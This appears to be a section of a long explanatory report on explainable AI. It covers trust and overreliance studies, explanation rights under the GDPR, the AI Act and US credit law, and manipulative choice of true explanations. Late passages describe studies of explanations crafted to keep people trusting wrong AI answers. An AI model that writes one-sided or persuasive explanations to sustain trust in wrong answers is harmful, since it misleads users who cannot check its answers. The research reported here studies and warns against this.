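These experiments mostly predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find papers and extract results. By October 2026, it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

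Explanations look better in the update than in 2024, because studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. The update treats this result as exploratory, since those studies may also have differed in other ways. The larger gains would also appear if explanations simply persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were, as it clearly was, on average, on decision tasks.

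### How much explanation restores trust?

The amount of explanation can also change trust as an attitude. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course who had submitted an essay for peer grading. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly varied what students saw alongside their final grade, then asked how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

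| What learners saw | Grade well below their own estimate | Grade close to their own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| All of this, plus the original grades and the adjustments | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Learners who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less than other learners did when they saw only the grade. Describing the grading procedure removed this difference, but adding more figures brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused learners or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, the amount of explanation made no reliable difference to trust.

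The groups were small, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Learners probably did not follow the middle explanation in detail, since it referred to an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". It may have worked because they could still see from it that the procedure corrected for bias.

The experiment did not test whether learners' trust was justified. A learner with a wrong grade would have been better off staying suspicious and asking for a review. Seeking the amount of explanation that produces the most trust therefore makes sense only if the system deserves that trust. Mei and colleagues also warn that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust, but they want users to be able to decide for themselves whether a system is trustworthy.

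### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with AI did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, recommendations and confidence scores without explanations produced the same benefit. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, so the list supports their theory but is not an independent test of it.

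Similar-looking explanations can differ greatly in how much they help a reader check an AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. If it calls a film review positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

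Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the related idea that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, in five studies with 731 people. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer.

Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

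On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest, 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance because tracing a route was much easier than finding one. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to check, and they worked no better than no explanation. When the highlighting changed colour after the route crossed a wall, participants accepted no wrong answers, although only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

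These results count against the view that overreliance is an unavoidable human bias. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. In the invented loan case, an explanation can show the date of the missed payment, which the officer can check against the bank's records. This could help the officer catch wrong data but not a wrong forecast, because no explanation can yet show whether the applicant will repay.

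Faithfulness, which is essential for debugging, may therefore matter less to users. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, the user mainly needs to be able to check the answer. For example, a person might guess the solution to a puzzle and prove it afterwards. The proof does not describe how they found the solution, but anyone who can follow it can confirm that the solution is right.

### Answers from language models

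Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, link this to training on human preferences, since people tend to favour longer and more detailed answers. These explanations give reasons to accept the answer, but they may not reflect how the model produced it.

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an invented model called Theta. The researchers prepared its responses in advance and varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

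Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This fits the maze results, because a link gives users an easy way to check the answer. However, language models sometimes cite inaccurate or invented sources, and in an earlier study of AI search, people rarely clicked on the links.

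People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained contradictions than when there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, so the evidence is limited. If newer models write more consistent text but still make mistakes, users may lose one of the clues that something is wrong.

Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less inclined to ask a follow-up question. Showing the model's uncertainty might counteract this. Kim and colleagues cite experiments that highlighted uncertain parts of a response or added phrases expressing uncertainty. Only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately.

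More recently, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested the written reasoning that many models now display, in an experiment where users could not verify the solution. Both this reasoning and explanations written afterwards made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. Only two-sided ("dual") explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bansal and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a pilot study, where highlighting the evidence for both possible answers led to less overreliance than highlighting the evidence for only one.

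*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that people's attitudes towards AI are a better predictor than their demographic characteristics of whether they catch its errors, and that people with favourable attitudes rely on it too much. An explanation that makes users feel more positive about AI in general could therefore make them less careful with a particular answer.

### Does admitting the use of AI cost trust?

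Transparency can also change how far people trust someone who uses the system. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how disclosing the use of AI affects trust in people and organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed it less than those who did not. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to participants seeing AI use as a less legitimate way of doing the work.

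The loss of trust was smaller among participants who viewed technology favourably or believed that AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. It occurred whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People lost even more trust when someone else exposed their use of AI. A professor who uses AI to grade essays therefore keeps the most trust by staying silent, unless somebody finds out, in which case the professor loses more trust than by disclosing it. Relying on voluntary disclosure would penalise honest people unless those who stay silent face a real chance of exposure.

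A fall in trust can be justified. A student who learns that a professor used AI to grade an essay may reasonably wonder how carefully the professor read it. To judge whether that reaction is appropriate, a researcher would have to compare the quality of grading with and without AI. The lower trust would be unfair to the professor if the quality were the same, but if grading with AI were worse, disclosure would have corrected an overly favourable impression.

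### Goodwill and honesty

Trust between people depends on more than accurate information. Weller cites *Prosocial Lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) to question the common belief that openness and honesty build trust. Levine and Schweitzer found that prosocial lies, which are deliberate deceptions that benefit the person deceived, can increase trust both among the people deceived and among those who observe the lie.

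Weller's explanation is that humans evolved in groups where it mattered a great deal who was on their side. A well-meant lie can signal goodwill, which may have mattered more for survival than truthfulness. If this is right, users might place more trust in a friendly system that seems to care about them than in a blunt one that accurately lists its faults.

Levine and Schweitzer's results also limit this conclusion. Well-meant lies increased trust in the liar's goodwill, measured by how much money people would hand over in the hope of getting some back. In a separate game, such lies reduced people's willingness to rely on the liar's statements without verifying them. The second game is closer to a user's decision whether to accept an AI's answer. A chatbot's kindness might reasonably persuade someone that its makers mean well, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot has the right dose of a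 medicine.

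## What does an explanation give a person who wants to contest a decision?

An explanation can help a refused loan applicant check the decision for mistakes, such as a wrong figure in the records or a rule the lender should not have applied. It can also show the applicant what to change before applying again. An explanation that serves one purpose may do little for the other.

### Several true answers to one refusal

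The refused applicant in the loan example scored 38 + 20 − 10 = 48, for income, 4 years in the job and a payment missed in the last two years, and needed 60. The lender could truthfully give any of these explanations:

| What the lender tells the applicant | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 thousand euros more income would have been enough | 50 + 20 − 10 | 60 |
| 2 thousand euros more income and no missed payment would have been enough | 40 + 20 − 0 | 60 |
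| Two more years in the same job, on the same income and with every payment on time, will be enough if the rules stay the same | 38 + 30 − 0 | 68 |

Suppose the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake. An applicant who is told only that they need 12 thousand euros more income has no reason to look for the error. Software that searches for a single change that would reverse the decision would not mention the missed payment, because removing it raises the score only to 58. Yet correcting the record would reduce the extra income needed from 12 thousand euros to 2 thousand. To find the error, the applicant needs to see the recorded inputs and how each one affected the score.

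Someone, usually the lender, therefore has to choose which explanation to give. Choosing the one with the smallest change does not solve the problem, because there is no natural way to compare a thousand euros with a year in a job. The lender may prefer an explanation that leads to few disputes. Applicants can rarely dispute that they earn too little, but they may check a reported missed payment against their bank statements. The lender could easily give all three explanations here, but a model with hundreds of inputs has more counterfactuals than anyone could read, and each one reveals a little about the model.

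### Advice that the applicant cannot use

*Recourse* is a person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing things within their control. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual explanation provides recourse only if the applicant can make the change it describes and the lender then approves the loan.

The applicant may be unable to make the change. An extra 12 thousand euros is a raise of almost a third, which most people could get only by changing jobs. The counterfactual is true only if nothing but the applicant's income changes, and a new job would also reset the years of employment to zero. The score would then fall to 50 + 0 − 10 = 40, and the new job would have to pay 70 thousand euros for the applicant to pass.

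The same assumption can make the advice too pessimistic. With 6.4 years in the job and one missed payment, the applicant would score exactly 60, so the advice would be to wait 2.4 years. But the missed payment would no longer count by then. If it happened 20 months ago, it stops counting in four months, and a month after that the applicant passes with just over 60 points. Software given only the formula's three inputs cannot work this out, because the inputs include the number of missed payments but not their dates.

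Other changes are possible but unfair to demand. Staying in the same job for two more years might mean putting up with a bad employer. An applicant whose bank wrongly recorded a missed payment should not have to earn more to make up for the error. These applicants have reason to challenge the data or the rule, and advice on how to satisfy the rule may distract them from doing so.

An update to the model can also make the advice worthless. Suppose the applicant waits two years, but the lender reduces the points for each year in the job from five to three. The applicant then scores 38 + 18 = 56, and the lender refuses again. Lenders have legitimate reasons to update their models, for instance when the economy changes or when applicants learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. A lender could promise to honour its old rules for a fixed period, but it would then have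 to grant some loans that the new model rates as too risky.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. People can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

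Lawyers long disagreed about whether this phrase gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that it does. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK little except that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, the court ruled that this explanation was not enough, and the ruling became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act, although the company had provided nothing further.

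CK then asked a Vienna court to enforce the ruling, and the court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the same rule produced over a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate. CK had reason to be suspicious, because the information CK had received indicated very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal indicated the opposite.

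The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much CK was entitled to know. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The Court of Justice suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

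That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which can leave out the fact most likely to be wrong. In the loan example, a statement about income alone would probably not be enough, because the applicant would not learn that the lender had also used payment records and years in the job. According to the judgment, people also have a separate right to see their personal data and check that it is correct. An applicant who uses both rights should be able to look for errors and learn what would have changed the decision.

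Checking the explanation itself is harder. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let CK check it. But it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result it actually used, including why that result differed from the one it had given CK.

### Trade secrets

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret, but the Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule.

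This changes the position in other countries too. In Germany, according to Blasek (2025), the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that trade secrecy protected the score formula, the weights and the choice of comparison groups. Blasek adds that refused applicants could fail to get an explanation from anyone, because the bank would say it had made no automated decision of its own and the credit agency that supplied the score would give only general information.

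The Court of Justice had already narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score largely determines whether another company will enter into a contract. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to its customer.

If an authority can see the secret, someone with power over the company can check its explanation, even if the applicant never sees the formula. Much depends on whether the authority has the expertise to do this. The law firm CMS, in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), notes that the judgment leaves open how much companies must hand over and how authorities will keep it safe. It advises companies to write explanations that are sufficient without the secret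 parts, which would also mean they don't have to hand those parts over.

### What Austrian authorities have done since

The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), applied the GDPR in detail to the case of a customer who was refused a contract for electricity and gas. In October 2023, a switching service applied to an energy supplier on the customer's behalf. Within a minute, the supplier sent a welcome message and then a refusal, which was based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier referred questions to the agency, which said the decision was entirely the supplier's.

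The authority decided that the agency had violated the customer's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It rejected the same complaint against the supplier, but found that neither company had explained enough. It gave both four weeks to explain, in terms an average person could understand, which data went into the score, which mathematical principles it was based on, and how each input affected the result. It also prohibited the agency from calculating scores about this customer for automated decisions without the customer's consent.

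By then, the customer's objections had already won some of what an explanation might have helped the customer get. After the customer threatened to sue over incorrect data, the agency's staff reviewed the score by hand and improved it. The supplier also offered a contract on different terms, but this came nearly three months after the refusal, and the customer had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. Both results came before either company had given a proper explanation.

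A later ruling limits who can use the right. In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered a request that a man had made to a credit agency in 2021, two years after a mail-order company looked up his score. The data protection authority and a lower court had both ordered the agency to explain its scoring. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the lower court's ruling because that court had not established that anyone had actually made an automated decision about him, and the possibility that the score had affected him was not enough.

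The ruling follows the wording of the GDPR, but in practice a shopper may not know whether a score is the reason an online store did not allow payment by invoice. The ruling also means that people cannot use this right to find out, before they apply for a loan, how an agency scores them.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision about them on a high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers nearly all the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking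 and access to public benefits.

In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) conclude that Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. They argue that it covers any use of a system that could substantially influence the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. This would help a loan applicant whose score was reviewed by a loan officer before the refusal. However, the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "predominantly" on a system's output, which could support a narrower reading.

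Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually cover fully automated refusals, and Article 86 will cover decisions in which people take part. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC asks for official guidelines that prevent companies from using this division to give people incomplete or contradictory answers.

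It is less clear when people can start using Article 86. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the annex until 2 December 2027, while those for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. On this basis, Article 86 is already in force.

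Two provisions may still prevent people from relying on it. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a lender could argue that its scoring system is not yet legally high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every credit-scoring system that private lenders use today, possibly for years. Public authorities must bring their systems into line by August 2030.

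An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the annex, which already exists, and that delaying developers' duties is no reason to delay explanations. The Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR in light of its protective purpose and could do the same here. But the wording on existing systems is a serious obstacle, and applicants would be unwise to count on Article 86 before December 2027.

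### Reasons for refusal in US credit law

In the US, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require this whether a person or a computer made the decision. The lender generally has 30 days to send this notice, and it cannot simply state that the applicant's score was too low.

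In the loan example, the notice might list insufficient income, short employment and a missed payment. This would alert the applicant to a possible error in the payment record. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes in it. But the lender does not have to say how much each factor counted, so the applicant would not learn that they needed 12 more points.

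The official commentary on Regulation B also suggests that a lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Suppose those people on average earn 45 thousand euros, have 4 years in the job and have missed half a payment, which gives 45 + 20 − 5 = 60 points. The applicant is 7 points behind on income, 5 behind on payments and level on employment, so the notice would list income and the missed payment. This makes it harder for the lender to choose whichever reason suits it best, although the result still depends on the comparison group.

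| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, with significant effects | Based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit, automated or not |
| Who explains | The company responsible, including a credit agency whose score is decisive | The deployer | The lender |
| What the person learns | How the company used their data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The main reasons for refusal |

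US applicants get notices from the lender without having to start a dispute, which makes the notices easy to use. The European rights cover far more than credit and can require a fuller explanation, but people usually have to ask for it. BEUC therefore wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly whenever they refuse to explain.

### Do these rights change outcomes?

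The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. Most people lack the time, money and expertise to use it, and a person who sees only their own case cannot easily detect unfairness towards a group. Edwards and Veale put more hope in measures that do not depend on individual complaints, such as impact assessments, certification and action by regulators.

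The Austrian cases largely support them. In a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year, CK won in 2019 but was still trying to enforce the ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years later. The man who wrote to a credit agency in 2021 won an order in his favour, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the ruling that upheld it. The energy customer got a better score, but this resulted from a threat to sue and a manual review.

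Court cases are a biased sample. When a lender corrects a wrong payment record after a phone call, there is no court judgment, so court cases probably understate how often an explanation helps. But they also leave out everyone who was refused and never asked why. Counting the decisions that companies reverse after giving an explanation would be better evidence.

Disclosure had a much larger effect in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a US lawsuit over care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The state used a formula to set each person's budget and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Once the plaintiffs obtained the formula, their experts found serious faults in the data and statistics behind it. In 2016, a federal court held that the formula set budgets arbitrarily and violated the right to due process.

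An individual explanation would probably not have revealed those faults, because each person would have seen only how the formula applied to them. The plaintiffs had civil liberties lawyers, statistical experts and a judge who could order the state to act. The Austrian energy customer also had help from the privacy organisation noyb. BEUC proposes that people first request an explanation and then take any sign of a violation to a regulator. This would spare them from proving the whole case themselves, but only if the regulator has the staff to investigate.

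## What do deployers gain, and when does an explanation become manipulation?

Deployers both receive and give explanations. A lender that buys scoring software usually cannot inspect it fully, yet must answer to applicants and regulators for the results. The lender relies on the developer to explain what the system is for, where it fails and how staff should supervise it. The lender then writes its own explanations for loan officers and applicants, whose interests may differ from its own.

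### What a deployer needs from the developer

A deployer first needs to know the system's intended use, because a formula that a developer tested on small consumer loans may work badly for mortgages. The deployer also needs to know the system's known failures, such as poor predictions for people with irregular incomes, and its *error profile*, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake, overall and for different groups.

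The overall figure is not enough. Suppose the developer in the loan example reports that the formula refuses 10% of applicants who would have repaid, but the lender has many more customers who recently changed jobs than the developer had in its tests.

| Applicants who would have repaid | Wrongly refused | Share in the developer's tests | Share among the lender's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over two years in the same job | 5% | 80% | 40% |
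| Recently changed jobs | 30% | 20% | 60% |

In the developer's tests, the overall rate was 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. For this lender, it will be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%. A lender can work this out before buying the software if it knows the rate for each group. If it knows only the average, it will find out through complaints or not at all.

Finally, the deployer needs oversight instructions covering which cases a person should review, what that person may overrule, and when to stop using the system.

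Model cards are supposed to supply much of this. Mei and colleagues consider them useful but note that requiring developers to publish a document does not make it informative or easy to understand. Developers may also lack the information themselves. For example, a developer who bought the training data may not know who is missing from it. Mei and colleagues suggest asking users to report failures, so that developers can add weaknesses to the cards that their own tests missed.

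The EU's AI Act will make much of this list a legal duty for high-risk systems once its postponed rules take effect. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures, and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, assign oversight to competent people with real authority, and monitor the system. Deployers who have reason to think the system poses a risk must inform the developer and suspend its use.

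A developer selling software has a reason to describe its weaknesses briefly. A lender that relies on the developer's account is in much the same position as its own customers, who also depend on an account written by someone who wants them to agree.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

Weller's worry that a deployer could soothe users with an empty explanation comes from a photocopier experiment in the 1970s.

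*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine in a New York university library. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, others an empty reason ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

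| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The top row shows the famous result, the only one Weller reports. Langer and colleagues attributed it to habit, arguing that people recognise the pattern of a request followed by a reason and agree without considering the reason. When the favour was large, the empty reason made no difference. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to start thinking once agreeing took some effort.

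The famous result depends on the difference between 9 people agreeing and 14. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a statistical critique, combines the results for small and large favours. In the combined data, agreement rises from 37.5% with no reason to 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. The first increase, 12.5 percentage points, has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

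Later copier experiments did not find the same effect. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports that people were less willing to let someone go ahead who said "because I don't want to wait" than someone who said "because I feel really sick". If any "because" were enough, both reasons should have worked equally well. Two further experiments, with 42 and 96 people, also failed to replicate the original result, although they did not follow the original procedure exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

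The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a 2018 trial that tested giving reasons in text messages reminding teenagers to wear an activity monitor. Adding "because your participation is precious" made no reliable difference to how long they wore it.

The copier study is therefore weak evidence that deployers can reassure people with empty explanations. If its pattern is real, such explanations should work better when little is at stake, such as when choosing a song, than when people have a lot to lose, such as when taking out a loan.

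### Empty explanations from software

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) moved the experiment to a mock-up of a nutrition app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third saw explanations of what the app calculated and how certain it was.

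None of the ten people in the first group chose the salad, compared with four of ten in each of the other two. Ratings on most questions about trust were also higher with both kinds of explanation. The groups were small, all the participants had a background in IT, and the researchers did not test the results statistically.

One of the empty explanations also made a claim, though it gave no evidence. It told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to this promise.

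In a larger experiment, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) asked 189 people to work out the best age to start drawing a US state pension. Participants practised on ten invented cases and then did ten more without help. After each practice case, one group read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. Another read a useful one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A third group saw only the correct answers.

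| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI, so satisfaction was again a poor measure of whether explanations helped.

However, empty explanations did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. The same researchers found no significant benefit to satisfaction in an earlier experiment with chess puzzles, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never increased people's reported trust, and they reduced trust in a classifier that was right 97% of the time. None of the explanations persuaded people to trust a classifier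 that was right only 3% of the time.

So people may not notice that an explanation is empty, but there is little evidence that adding an empty explanation reliably wins them over. Eiband and colleagues suggest comparing a real explanation with both an empty one and none. If the empty one produces just as many sales, the information in the real one is not what persuades customers.

A deployer cannot safely leave this check to a language model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of energy forecasts on two models instead of human readers. The explanations made the models more confident but no more accurate, and a control test suggested that the presence of text mattered more than its content. Explanations also made the models worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data.

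### Choosing among true explanations

A deployer that wants to steer people does not need empty or false explanations. It can choose among true ones, as Weller warns.

Suppose an online shop ranks headphones by adding up three scores: how well each pair fits the shopper's past purchases, how highly other customers rate it, and how much profit the shop makes on it.

| Headphones | Fit | Ratings | Profit | Total |
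|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (€120) | 30 | 25 | 20 | 75 |
| B (€80) | 35 | 28 | 5 | 68 |
| C (€150) | 25 | 20 | 22 | 67 |

The shop recommends A. It could tell the shopper that A suits their past purchases and has good ratings. Both statements are true, but without the profit score, B would have beaten A by 63 points to 55. This explanation is not faithful by Weller's definition, because it hides an important detail.

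A cleverer explanation would show the shopper all the scores for A and C. The shopper would see that A fits better, has better ratings and even earns the shop less than C. This is a complete and accurate account of why A ranked above C, but a comparison with B would have shown that A came first only because it earned the shop more than B.

Nobody at the shop has to plan this. Software could test both comparisons on thousands of shoppers and keep whichever sells more of A. It would probably drop the comparison with B, because some shoppers who saw it would buy the cheaper pair. Any intent to deceive would therefore be hard to find, but the managers are still responsible, since they set the software to maximise sales and let it determine what customers learn.

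Some selection is unavoidable because few shoppers want to read every product's scores. The selection becomes manipulative when the deployer chooses facts for their effect on sales rather than their relevance to the shopper's decision. One remedy is to include the strongest reason against the recommendation, which here is that B is cheaper and scores higher on both fit and ratings.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* provides some evidence for this remedy. In its experiment, half of an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions were wrong. People who read only arguments for the AI's answer accepted 66% of answers. People who read arguments on both sides accepted 57%, the same as people who saw no explanation. Of the accepted answers, 44% were wrong among people who read one side and 41% among those who read both. This difference is small, and each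 group had only 25 people.

### Explanations that keep trust in a wrong answer

Steering does more harm when the recommendation is wrong. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies *adversarial explanation attacks*, in which someone rewrites the explanation of a wrong answer so that people continue to trust the answer. An outsider could do this by tampering with the software that passes text from the model to the screen, but a deployer already controls that text.

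The researchers gave 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Every question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. The explanations varied in their type of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. After reading each explanation, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

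| Average trust | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Rating based on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which trust is almost the same for right and wrong answers. But this row covers only the ratings that people based on the explanation, roughly 65% of the total. If someone recognised a wrong answer from their own knowledge, their rating would usually be in the second row. Across all the questions, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so the explanations did not completely hide the errors.

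More worryingly, people trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine, in business and on difficult questions in general. These are the cases where people are most likely to need an AI's help and least able to check it.

The most persuasive explanations resembled expert advice. In most subjects, citations and statistics increased trust, and a neutral tone generally worked better than flattery or sympathy. The best-performing combination raised trust in wrong answers 0.91 points above trust in right ones. That figure probably overstates the combination's effect, because the researchers compared 126 combinations and some would have scored high by chance.

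Participants aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than right ones, compared with 1.07 points less among the small group aged 65 and over. The gap was also smaller for people with less formal education (0.19) than for those with a bachelor's degree (0.56).

Fan and colleagues also count people who strongly trusted AI beforehand among the most vulnerable. These participants rated wrong answers relatively high, at 4.61 on average, but rated right answers 5.78. They were more trusting overall, yet they separated right from wrong answers better than most other groups. Whether they count as vulnerable depends on whether the danger is trusting wrong answers too much or failing to tell them apart from right ones.

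Deployers who mislead people may not eventually lose their trust. Average trust did fall in the experiment, from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, and it fell much further after long runs of misleading explanations that participants had "detected". But the researchers counted any trust rating of 3 or below as a detection, so a participant who distrusted everything would have produced long runs of detections followed by more low ratings. Outside the laboratory, people may never learn that an answer was wrong.

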